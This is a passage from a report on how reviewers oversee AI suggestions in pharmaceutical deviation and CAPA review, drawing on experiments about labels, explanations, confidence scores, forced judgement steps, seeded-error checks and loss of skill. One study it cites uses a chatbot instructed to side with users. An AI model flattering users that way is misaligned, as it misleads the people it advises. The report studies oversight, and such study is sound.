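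The chest X-ray study gives the strongest evidence that review helps. The AI alone missed two of the seven images with lesions, while the radiologists who used it found 90.4% of such images on average, but with many false alarms. For serious deviations, catching more of them could justify the false alarms.

Human review can catch wrong advice, so it isn't useless, but Green's objection to rules that assume it works still stands. The same rule would apply to a circuit board inspector who catches 86% of wrong predictions and to a document checker who catches 31% of the errors that require understanding a definition. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both.

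In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) describe drills in which an organisation tests whether its staff recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. They argue that these drills should become a standard part of risk management. A plant could run the first drill before the deviation tool goes live, using closed deviations that the tool gets wrong, and refuse to adopt the tool if the reviewers miss too many mistakes.

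The drill should also include correct suggestions. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can make people reject too much advice, and the Siemens workers did reject correct warnings.

Making approval conditional on a drill also changes who is responsible for a later failure. If the drill shows that reviewers miss two-thirds of the errors that depend on the plant's definitions, and the plant still uses the tool for those cases, it cannot reasonably give "reviewer error" as the root cause when such an error gets through.

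## Experiments on labels, explanations, confidence scores and forced steps

If reviewers miss too many errors in a drill, the plant can try changing the review screen before it gives up on the tool. It can change the label's wording, whether the tool explains its suggestions, how it displays uncertainty, when the suggestion appears and what the reviewer has to enter. Researchers have tested most of these features, usually on students, online volunteers or doctors.

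A good feature makes people reject more wrong suggestions without rejecting many more right ones. In these experiments, a plain AI label made no measurable difference, and explanations often made people agree more with wrong advice. Requiring a written reason for each decision gave the most encouraging result, but that result comes from a single experiment, done with students.

### Labels and disclaimers

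A label should help by making people check more closely. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each person discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. One group saw a permanent banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot or how sure they were afterwards that they had been in the right.

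Stronger banners, which warned that the chatbot might agree even with mistaken users, lowered trust slightly but did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence. Advice about a quarrel is very different from a suggested risk class, and the participants may have known without the banner that they were talking to software. Still, asking reviewers whether a label made them more cautious is a poor way for a plant to judge the label, because they could sincerely say yes and still approve the same wrong classes.

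An instruction to verify the advice worked somewhat better. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 online participants two difficult logic questions and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information.

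On the logic questions, when wrong advice contradicted their first answer, people switched to the advice in 56% of cases without the reminder and 44% with it. People with the reminder followed right advice no less often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. On the jars, the reminder did not clearly improve this. It added little time, but people found the advice less helpful.

Neither experiment shows whether a label still works after months of use. Each participant in the study by Bo and colleagues answered only four questions, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the same concern about standard disclaimers on many kinds of AI response. Neither paper measured a decline in a label's effect, so varying the label to suit the case is a sensible precaution that lacks direct evidence. Where Article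 50 requires a notice, the provider must show it whether or not it helps people catch errors.

### Explanations and cited sources

An explanation should let the reviewer find any faults in the tool's reasoning. But it also contains arguments for the suggestion, and a reviewer who does not check them may become more convinced that the suggestion is right.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), the randomised study of biased AI described earlier, also tested explanations. About half of the 457 clinicians saw image-based explanations of the model's predictions. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

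Some explanations showed the model's fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician still had to realise that the highlighting revealed a fault and then discount the prediction.

Explanations may also add little when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

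Explanations from language models are written in fluent prose, which is closer to what a deviation tool would display. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from a model that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the model's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

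| Share of participants who answered correctly | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Model wrong | 22% | 17% | 32% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but adding an explanation removed most of their benefit on wrong answers.

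Of the 308 people who had sources, 189 never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Opening sources roughly doubled the time per question, from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes. The people who opened sources may also have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not account for the whole difference in accuracy.

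The sources in this experiment were mostly accurate and relevant. However, a source is less useful when the reader misjudges what it supports. The dermatology doctors using CORA often made this mistake when they gave up a correct answer.

People did catch more errors when the model's explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself. For example, the model said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People could check the claim against those figures, which put the share at about half. They were right 30% of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction and 17% when it did not.

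*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. The heatmaps in the Siemens factory made checking easy, because a worker could compare the marked spot with a faultless board. In the leaflet case, a paragraph arguing that the fault is minor because it affected only a dozen cartons would take longer to check than the report itself, and might persuade the reviewer without being checked.

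Explanations can also make people overconfident. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

### Confidence scores and uncertain wording

A confidence score should help reviewers decide which suggestions to check most carefully. It is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the suggestions marked "70%" are right.

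The measured benefits are small and inconsistent. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people were more accurate with AI predictions than without them, and slightly more accurate still when they also saw how uncertain the predictions were. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. The trial of 72 doctors described earlier had a better result, but it combined a rating of each recommendation with information about the model's general accuracy.

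Calibrating the score may not be enough, because people do not always interpret a stated probability as intended. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions after adjusting a calibrated model's scores using prospect theory, an account of how people distort probabilities. This method would be awkward for a quality department, which would have to explain to an inspector why the screen showed 80% when the plant's own tests gave 70%.

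Designers can also mark doubt within a text. Bo and colleagues gave one group advice with red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. On the logic questions, participants resisted wrong advice in 62% of cases, up from 44%. They also seemed to follow right advice less often (52%, down from 66%), although that drop could have been due to chance. They took longer and rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. In a CAPA draft, the colours might mark an unusual phrase and miss a wrong batch number.

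Phrases such as "possibly low" are simpler, but that experiment did not include them. In a risk class, a reader could also mistake "possibly low" for a fourth level between low and medium.

### Withholding doubtful suggestions

A tool can also withhold a suggestion when it is likely to be wrong. Designers usually assume that people then decide as they would have without the tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025).

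Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For each of the six, a model predicted whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only decisions where the model's prediction was wrong or the researchers had marked it for hiding.

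| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have read a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in that group had first confirmed that it meant no such thing.

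A reviewer could make the same mistake with the deviation tool, taking "Undecided" beside the leaflet report to mean that the tool had checked for a serious deviation and found none. Missing a serious deviation is the worse error here, so a threshold that hides weak suggestions could do harm while making the tool's error rate look better.

Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the problem. Among clinicians who had used one before, the share of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points among the others. The experienced group also included more physicians and older people, so experience may not explain the difference. Jabbour and colleagues cite *Learning to Trust* (2026) as evidence that people can learn how far to trust an AI, but participants in that experiment found out after every judgement whether they were right. A reviewer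 may not get that feedback.

Unlike the clinical model, the deviation tool makes a single prediction per report, so the reviewer would see either a suggestion or none. An earlier study, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), used this arrangement, and withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong ones. But on images the model got wrong, people's accuracy was at about chance level, whatever they were shown. Cases where a tool withholds its suggestion may be hard for the reviewer too, which is a reason to send them to a second person.

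Real tools would also be worse at selecting which predictions to withhold. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could hide every wrong prediction. A tool that uses a confidence threshold would still show wrong predictions with high confidence scores.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some had to click to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

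When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion named the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forced step. People without any AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so the steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all the questions, people with forced steps did no better than those without, and they found the system more complex. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another.

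Forced steps also worked better for people who enjoy demanding mental work. *AI Watchdog* later reported that three forced steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The failure was clearest among participants who least enjoyed demanding mental work. A quality department cannot assume that all its reviewers enjoy such work, particularly after many files in the same week.

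Advice can still sway people who decide first. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered alone before seeing wrong advice, yet more than half switched to it on the logic questions when they had no disclaimer or other aid. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's on average. They moved towards the AI's estimates whether or not this improved their own.

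The record of a first judgement should also let reviewers say that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice were less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. So a reviewer who needs the batch record before classifying the leaflet case should be able to say so before seeing the AI's suggestion of "low".

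Designers can go further and withhold the answer. Bo and colleagues gave another group the model's reasoning without its conclusion, so participants had to work out the recommendation themselves. On the logic questions, this group resisted wrong advice in 63% of cases, up from 44%. On the jars, they took nearly twice as long over the advice relative to their first answer, and many ignored good advice. This design suits a tutor better than a deviation tool, which the plant bought partly to save time.

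### Written reasons

A required reason should make the reviewer look for a fact that supports the decision. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this on university students who had written a short research proposal. A language model gave each student eight suggestions for improving the proposal. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant source of data, a false conclusion about the results and an unsuitable structure.

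The researchers asked 129 students to accept or reject suggestions, and randomly assigned some of them to give a written reason for each decision. Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They also accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, though that difference could be due to chance. Giving reasons therefore made students more selective rather than just more suspicious. Both groups had seen a note that AI content can include mistakes, but the students who didn't have to give reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions.

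Students who did not simply accept everything took longer with reasons. Their median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion.

Many of the reasons were poor. Students wrote "stronger evidence" or "it's reasonable" when they accepted a flawed suggestion, and some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting several suggestions. Ten of the 64 students still accepted all eight suggestions. Requiring a reason may have helped partly by slowing people down, and reviewers could learn to fill it in with stock phrases. Requiring a specific fact from the file would make that harder, but the experiment did not test this.

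The participants were students revising their own work once, in class, whereas a reviewer would write such reasons every day about other people's reports. The errors are still similar to those in a CAPA draft, which may cite a procedure that does not apply or draw the wrong conclusion from an inspection.

### Pre-filled fields and one-click acceptance

A pre-filled field makes acceptance the easiest choice. If the deviation tool has already entered "low", the reviewer only has to sign to accept it, while changing it to "high" takes at least one more action.

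The closest evidence on such differences in effort is the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which having to type a correction made people reject fewer suggestions. They rejected fewer right suggestions as well as fewer wrong ones, so overall accuracy was almost the same, at 68% with typing and 66% without. That trade-off would be poor for a plant where an uncorrected "low" does far more harm than an unnecessary inquiry.

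In that experiment, only rejection took extra work, while Tao and colleagues required a reason for either choice. The contrast suggests that a plant should ask for the same effort whether the reviewer accepts or changes the class, but this is tentative because the two experiments used different tasks and people.

Removing an "accept all" button may do little by itself. In a third group of 62 students, who could accept all the suggestions at once, 32% did. Among those who had to decide on each suggestion without giving reasons, 31% still accepted all eight. None of these experiments compared a pre-filled field with a blank one, so the case for leaving the class blank rests on judgement.

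### The features compared

| Feature | Measured effect | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI label | No detectable effect on trust or influence | One large experiment, on personal advice | Very little |
| Reminder to verify | Better use of advice on logic questions, no clear gain on estimates | One experiment; long-term effect unknown | Little time; people found advice less helpful |
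| Generated explanation | More agreement with both right and wrong advice | Good for factual questions; image explanations did not reliably correct errors | Can raise confidence without accuracy |
| Cited sources | 32% right instead of 22% when the model was wrong | One large experiment | About 30 seconds per question when the model was wrong; many people ignored them |
| Confidence score | Small gain or none | Mixed | Does not expose confident errors |
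| Highlighted uncertain words | More resistance to wrong advice, perhaps less use of right advice | One experiment | More time; lower ratings |
| Withheld suggestion | Fewer unneeded treatments than with wrong advice, but as many missed ones | One clinical experiment with near-perfect selection | Silence may look like reassurance |
| Judging first, waiting or asking for advice | 27% right instead of 8% when the AI was wrong; no effect in psychiatric decisions | Mixed | Extra steps; a 30-second wait in one version |
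| Reason for every decision | 41% of flawed suggestions accepted instead of 65% | One experiment with 129 students | About 22 seconds per suggestion |
| Extra work only for rejection | Fewer corrections of both wrong and right suggestions | One large experiment | More wrong suggestions get through |
| Blank field instead of a pre-filled one | No direct comparison in these experiments | Judgement alone | One extra click |

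### The review screen, redesigned

In the simplest version of the deviation tool, the reviewer opens the leaflet report, sees "low" already in the class field and signs. On the redesigned screen, the reviewer judges the case first, then compares that judgement with the tool's. The label "Judgement alone" marks the choices that no experiment here directly supports.

| Part of the screen | What the reviewer sees or does | Basis |
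|---|---|---|
| Opening view | The full incident report beside the plant's definitions of low, medium and high; no suggestion yet | Experiments on judging first, with mixed results |
| Class field | Blank | Judgement alone |
| First judgement | Chooses low, medium, high or "need more information" | Experiments for choosing first; judgement alone for the fourth option |
| Suggestion | "AI suggestion: LOW. The tool did not see the batch record", in a separate field | Judgement alone |
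| Evidence | The passage the tool relied on, marked in the full report | Experiments on sources and easy checks; judgement alone for showing it without a click |
| Explanation | No generated paragraph in favour of "low" | Experiments |
| Confidence | No percentage | Judgement alone, because the experiments disagree |
| No suggestion | "The tool has no suggestion. This deviation may still be serious." A second person also classes the case | Experiments for the risk; judgement alone for the wording and the second person |
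| Final class | Chooses the class and gives one fact from the file, whether or not it matches the tool's | Experiment for requiring a reason; judgement alone for requiring a fact |

The full report has to stay open because a tool that has misjudged the leaflets may also mark the wrong passage, such as "a dozen cartons" instead of the sentence about the dose. The reviewer who entered "high" at 10:04 would then see the tool suggest "low" with weak evidence beside it, and could keep "high" by writing that the leaflet gives the dose for another strength.

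The CAPA draft needs a different first step because its most dangerous error may be an omission. Before seeing the draft, the reviewer should list the other batches that ran on the line that night. The screen can then show that list beside the batches in the draft, so that the two missing ones would stand out. This recommendation is based on judgement rather than experimental evidence. The reviewer should then accept or reject each proposed action separately and give a reason, as the students did.

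At 22 seconds each, giving reasons for the risk class of forty deviations would take a manageable 15 minutes or so a week. If every CAPA draft contained five actions, reasons for those would add about 73 minutes. A plant that cannot spare this time could require reasons only for actions on deviations that the reviewer or the tool has classed as medium or high, but it would then get no reasons for actions on deviations that both had wrongly classed as low.

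None of these experiments tested the whole combination, and the parts may interfere with one another. For example, a reviewer who has already thought of a reason for a wrong first judgement may defend it against a correct suggestion. Before launch, the plant can compare the old and new screens using closed deviations with known classes, assigned to the screens at random. The test should include both correct and wrong suggestions. If the new screen raised the catch rate from 35% to 59%, as written reasons did for the students, the plant would need about 64 wrong suggestions per screen for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

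## What happens in use: override rates, seeded checks, loss of skill and inspection cases

A test on closed deviations before launch can show which review screen works better, but not how reviewers will behave a year later, after two thousand deviations with a tool that is nearly always right. Hospitals, airports and endoscopy clinics have long experience of people working with software every day. Their records come from real work but seldom include the right answer to each case, so the numbers are easy to misread.

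### Override rates in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may interrupt with an alert, for example that the drug interacts with another or that the dose is too high for a patient with weak kidneys. The doctor can follow the alert or override it and prescribe as planned. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

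Many of the overrides behind these figures were appropriate. The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) covers 23 studies, most of which had a pharmacist or physician compare a sample of overrides with the patient's chart and published guidelines. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

Two of those studies took place in intensive care units in 2016 and 2017. In one, clinicians overrode 92% of drug-interaction alerts, and a pharmacist judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. In the other, clinicians overrode about 87%, and none of the overrides counted as appropriate. The review does not give the second study's criteria, so stricter judging may explain part of the gap in appropriateness. A manager who saw only the override rates would think the two units worked in much the same way.

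Sometimes people have good reason to dismiss an alert because it is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that was meant to remind hospital staff to check a new patient's home medicines, but also appeared when an outpatient provider opened the record.

An override can also mean that the reviewer has postponed the decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient. The counts do not show whether they did so. A plant has the same problem if its software records "need more information" on the leaflet report as a rejection of the tool's suggestion of "low".

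Lower rates are no easier to interpret. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), with rates ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients with a prior painkiller of this kind on record, but only 4% for other patients (calculated by subtraction). Clinicians may have reasoned sensibly that the patient had already tolerated the drug, or they may have renewed old prescriptions out of habit, and the override rate is consistent with both.

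*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how too many false alerts can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians also dismiss the alerts that could have prevented harm. But a high override rate alone does not show that this has happened.

### The same rates for the deviation tool

The hospital percentages do not predict what reviewers will do with the deviation tool. An alert interrupts a doctor who has already decided, so it is easier to dismiss, whereas a suggested class arrives before the reviewer decides, so it is easier to accept. Override rates are just as hard to interpret for the deviation tool, though, as four invented sets of 1,000 deviations show. In each set, a reviewer who changes a wrong class always picks the right one.

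| Wrong suggestions | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones changed to wrong | Override rate | Catch rate | Wrong classes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 1% | 10% | 18 |
| 300 | 290 | 10 | 30% | 97% | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 290 | 30% | 100% | 290 |

An override rate of 1% can come from perfect review or from review that leaves the file worse than the tool did. A rate of 30% can mean that reviewers are correcting a bad tool's errors or replacing a good tool's correct suggestions with wrong ones. Of the figures in the table, ordinary records contain only the override rate.

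A change in the override rate is more informative. If reviewers at one site go from changing 6% of classes to 1% while the model and the mix of deviations stay the same, the plant has reason to investigate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers not to rely on a single override rate, and to also check response times, the reasons people give and later safety outcomes. For deviations, the safety measure could be the number of "low" cases that the plant later had to reopen.

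To calculate a catch rate, the plant needs cases with known answers, such as seeded errors. Airports use a similar method.

### False threats in real baggage

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or explosive into the image of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the threat. The hit rate is the share of these inserted threats that a screener reports.

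Threat image projection gives screeners more threats to find, gives them regular feedback and measures their performance on the job. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, write that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass an image test before they return to work.

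Riz à Porta and colleagues studied a European airport where screeners found 88% of the projected threats. They asked 51 of the screeners to rate a sample of 600 projected images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The screeners judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags and suitcases.

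Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real threats these screeners would find. The hit rate is better for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on a certification test. Similarly, a plant should use the catch rate from seeded errors to compare reviewers or months, and should expect it to overstate how well reviewers catch the tool's own mistakes.

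Riz à Porta and colleagues did not test whether projection makes screeners find more real threats. They expect it to, because people detect frequent targets better than rare ones and because feedback motivates them. That is plausible, but real bombs are too rare for an airport to test the idea against its own records.

An organisation can run such a system for years and learn little from it, as the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did. TSA screens passengers at nearly 440 airports. GAO's *Aviation Security*, an audit for the US Congress, found that in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014 some airports did not submit complete projection results, because software was incompatible and results did not upload automatically. TSA had also not carried out a national analysis of the results it did have.

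TSA fixed the reporting and analysed several months of data. In 2017, it told GAO that projection was an effective way to keep screeners vigilant but a poor basis for designing training, because the software introduces threats at random. TSA said it would rely more on other sources, including covert tests in which people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. But in 2015, TSA had found that earlier results from one covert testing programme were unreliable and probably too favourable, and it had hired a contractor to run independent tests.

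A plant could avoid part of TSA's difficulty by choosing its seeded errors deliberately. If it wants to know whether reviewers notice missing batches in a CAPA draft, it should seed that error several times and keep the results separate from those for wrong risk classes. Someone outside the reviewers' team should run the test, since a manager responsible for the catch rate has an incentive to choose easy cases.

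The library also has to be large. In 2016, EU aviation rules accepted projection as recurrent training only if the library had at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles. A quality department does not need thousands of cases, but it should not reuse the same ten every year, because reviewers talk to one another and will remember a striking case.

### Keeping false records out of the real file

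A screener's answer affects one bag for a few minutes, but a deviation record lasts for years and other people act on it. If an invented report of wrong leaflets entered the real file with a real batch number, the plant might hold back a good batch. The yearly review would include an event that never happened, and an inspector could fairly call the record false.

Seeded checks are safer when they use copies of closed deviations, with the dates and batch numbers changed so that reviewers do not recognise them. If a check instead uses a real, open deviation with a false suggestion, such as "low" where an expert has already decided on "high", the reviewer may accept it. If the software then fails to intervene, nobody investigates a serious event.

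The airport studies offer no guide to the rest, so these safeguards rest on the GMP record rules and on judgement:

- **Separate storage.** The seeded cases sit in their own database, and the software that serves them has no permission to write to the real one. A hidden "test" flag in the real database is too weak, because one programming mistake would release the case.
- **No signature.** The screen reveals the test as soon as the reviewer enters a final decision, so nobody signs a fictional record and the system sends out no tasks or batch holds.
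- **Matching documents.** A reviewer who wants to know what else ran on the line needs a batch record and a line schedule that fit the story. Without them, the case tests only how well people read the report.
- **Someone to call.** A reviewer may ring the packing hall about leaflets that do not exist. A named person who knows about the test must be able to intervene before a real line stops.
- **A daily count.** The number of seeded cases sent out must equal the number that came back, with none in the real file, the trend charts or the data used to retrain the model.

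Before launch, the plant should try to enter a seeded case in the real file and confirm that the system blocks it. The quality unit should approve a written procedure for the whole programme and be ready to show it to an inspector, who may otherwise wonder why a second set of deviations exists.

Twenty-nine seeded errors a year would add about 1.5% to the work of someone who reviews forty deviations a week, and would raise the share of under-classified cases in the queue from 1% to about 2.4%. That is enough to measure a catch rate, but wrong suggestions would probably still feel rare, so the plant should not expect much of the practice effect that airports hope for.

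Matching documents are the largest cost. A smaller plant could run a scheduled drill twice a year in a copy of the system, with almost no risk to the real file. The reviewers would know they were being tested and would probably read more carefully than usual, so the result would show what they can catch at their best.

### Endoscopists without their AI

Seeded errors measure how people work with the tool, but a plant also needs to know how they would manage without it, because the system may go down, the model may return "undecided", or an inspector may object to it.

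The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen in real time. A standard measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI assistance. They compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced endoscopists did 1,443 of these examinations, and that their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

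The most obvious explanation for the drop is that doctors who had got used to the markings searched less well without them, but other causes are possible because the examinations were not assigned at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and a seasonal or longer trend may have contributed. In the second period, the clinics also used AI for some patients and not for others. If patients more likely to have adenomas tended to get the AI, the detection rate among the rest would have fallen even with no loss of skill. The drop remained after statistical adjustment (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), but adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

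*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists before AI, with AI and after its removal, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
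|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was that inexperienced endoscopists improved while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a modest loss is still possible. Six of the 13 endoscopists found polyps less often than before, five more often and two about as often. Several of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, which makes their figures unreliable.

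Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors' unaided work during a period when the same doctors were using AI on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues measured unaided work after the AI was no longer available, and they suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. A reviewer who uses the deviation tool every day and works without it only during an outage is closer to the Polish doctors in the first study.

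Two other studies had more encouraging results. According to Pedersen and colleagues, a study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. But the study lasted three years, and doctors may improve over that time anyway. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study included only six endoscopists.

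Loss of skill is a reasonable worry but not an established effect. Spotting a polyp in a moving image is also quite different from judging a written report, so the size of the Polish drop can't be used to estimate any loss of skill in reviewing deviations.

A plant can watch for loss of skill only if it measured how well its reviewers worked unaided before it introduced the AI. The Polish comparison was possible because the clinics had detection rates from before they used AI. After launch, the judgements that reviewers enter before seeing the suggestion provide a continuing record, though an imperfect one, because reviewers who know a suggestion is coming may enter a quick guess.

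Small losses of skill will be hard to detect. Suppose reviewers working alone recognise 95% of high-risk deviations and the plant wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 90%. It would need more than 400 high-risk deviations before the launch and as many after it, or over 8,000 deviations in total if one in ten is high-risk. Most plants would do better to test reviewers periodically, without the tool, on a set of closed high-risk cases.

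### The Purolea warning letter

In October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent three days inspecting Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The FDA investigator found insects, filth and leaves in the facility. The company had released products without testing them for microbes and had not properly tested its ingredients. The FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), also has a section on the "inappropriate use" of AI.

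Purolea told the investigators that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make each product and what it must contain. FDA wrote that a company using AI in this way must review the documents to ensure they are accurate and comply with GMP. It treated Purolea's failure to do so as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which covers the quality unit's approval of procedures and specifications.

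FDA also recorded what it called overreliance on AI. Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation, which FDA requires under 21 CFR 211.100 as evidence that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. When the investigators pointed this out, the company said it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

Purolea had already stopped making drugs, so most of FDA's demands concern what it had sold and what it might do next:

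- It had to reply within 15 working days, list the discontinued drugs and explain how it would verify the products still on the market.
- It had to commit to notifying FDA before making drugs again.
- If it resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".
- FDA advised it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation before it seeks to resolve its status with the agency.

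FDA's condition covers "recommendations" as well as finished documents, so it would apply to advisories such as a proposed risk class. A plant that let every "low" classification take effect unread would have difficulty reconciling that practice with the letter. The condition binds only Purolea, but FDA based it on regulations that apply to every drug manufacturer.

FDA did not require the company to label AI text, validate the agents or log what they produced. It also did not identify any wrong statements in the AI-written documents. In an interview for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), the attorney Kalie Richardson called the material "completely inaccurate", but the letter establishes only that nobody had reviewed it adequately, which was enough for a violation.

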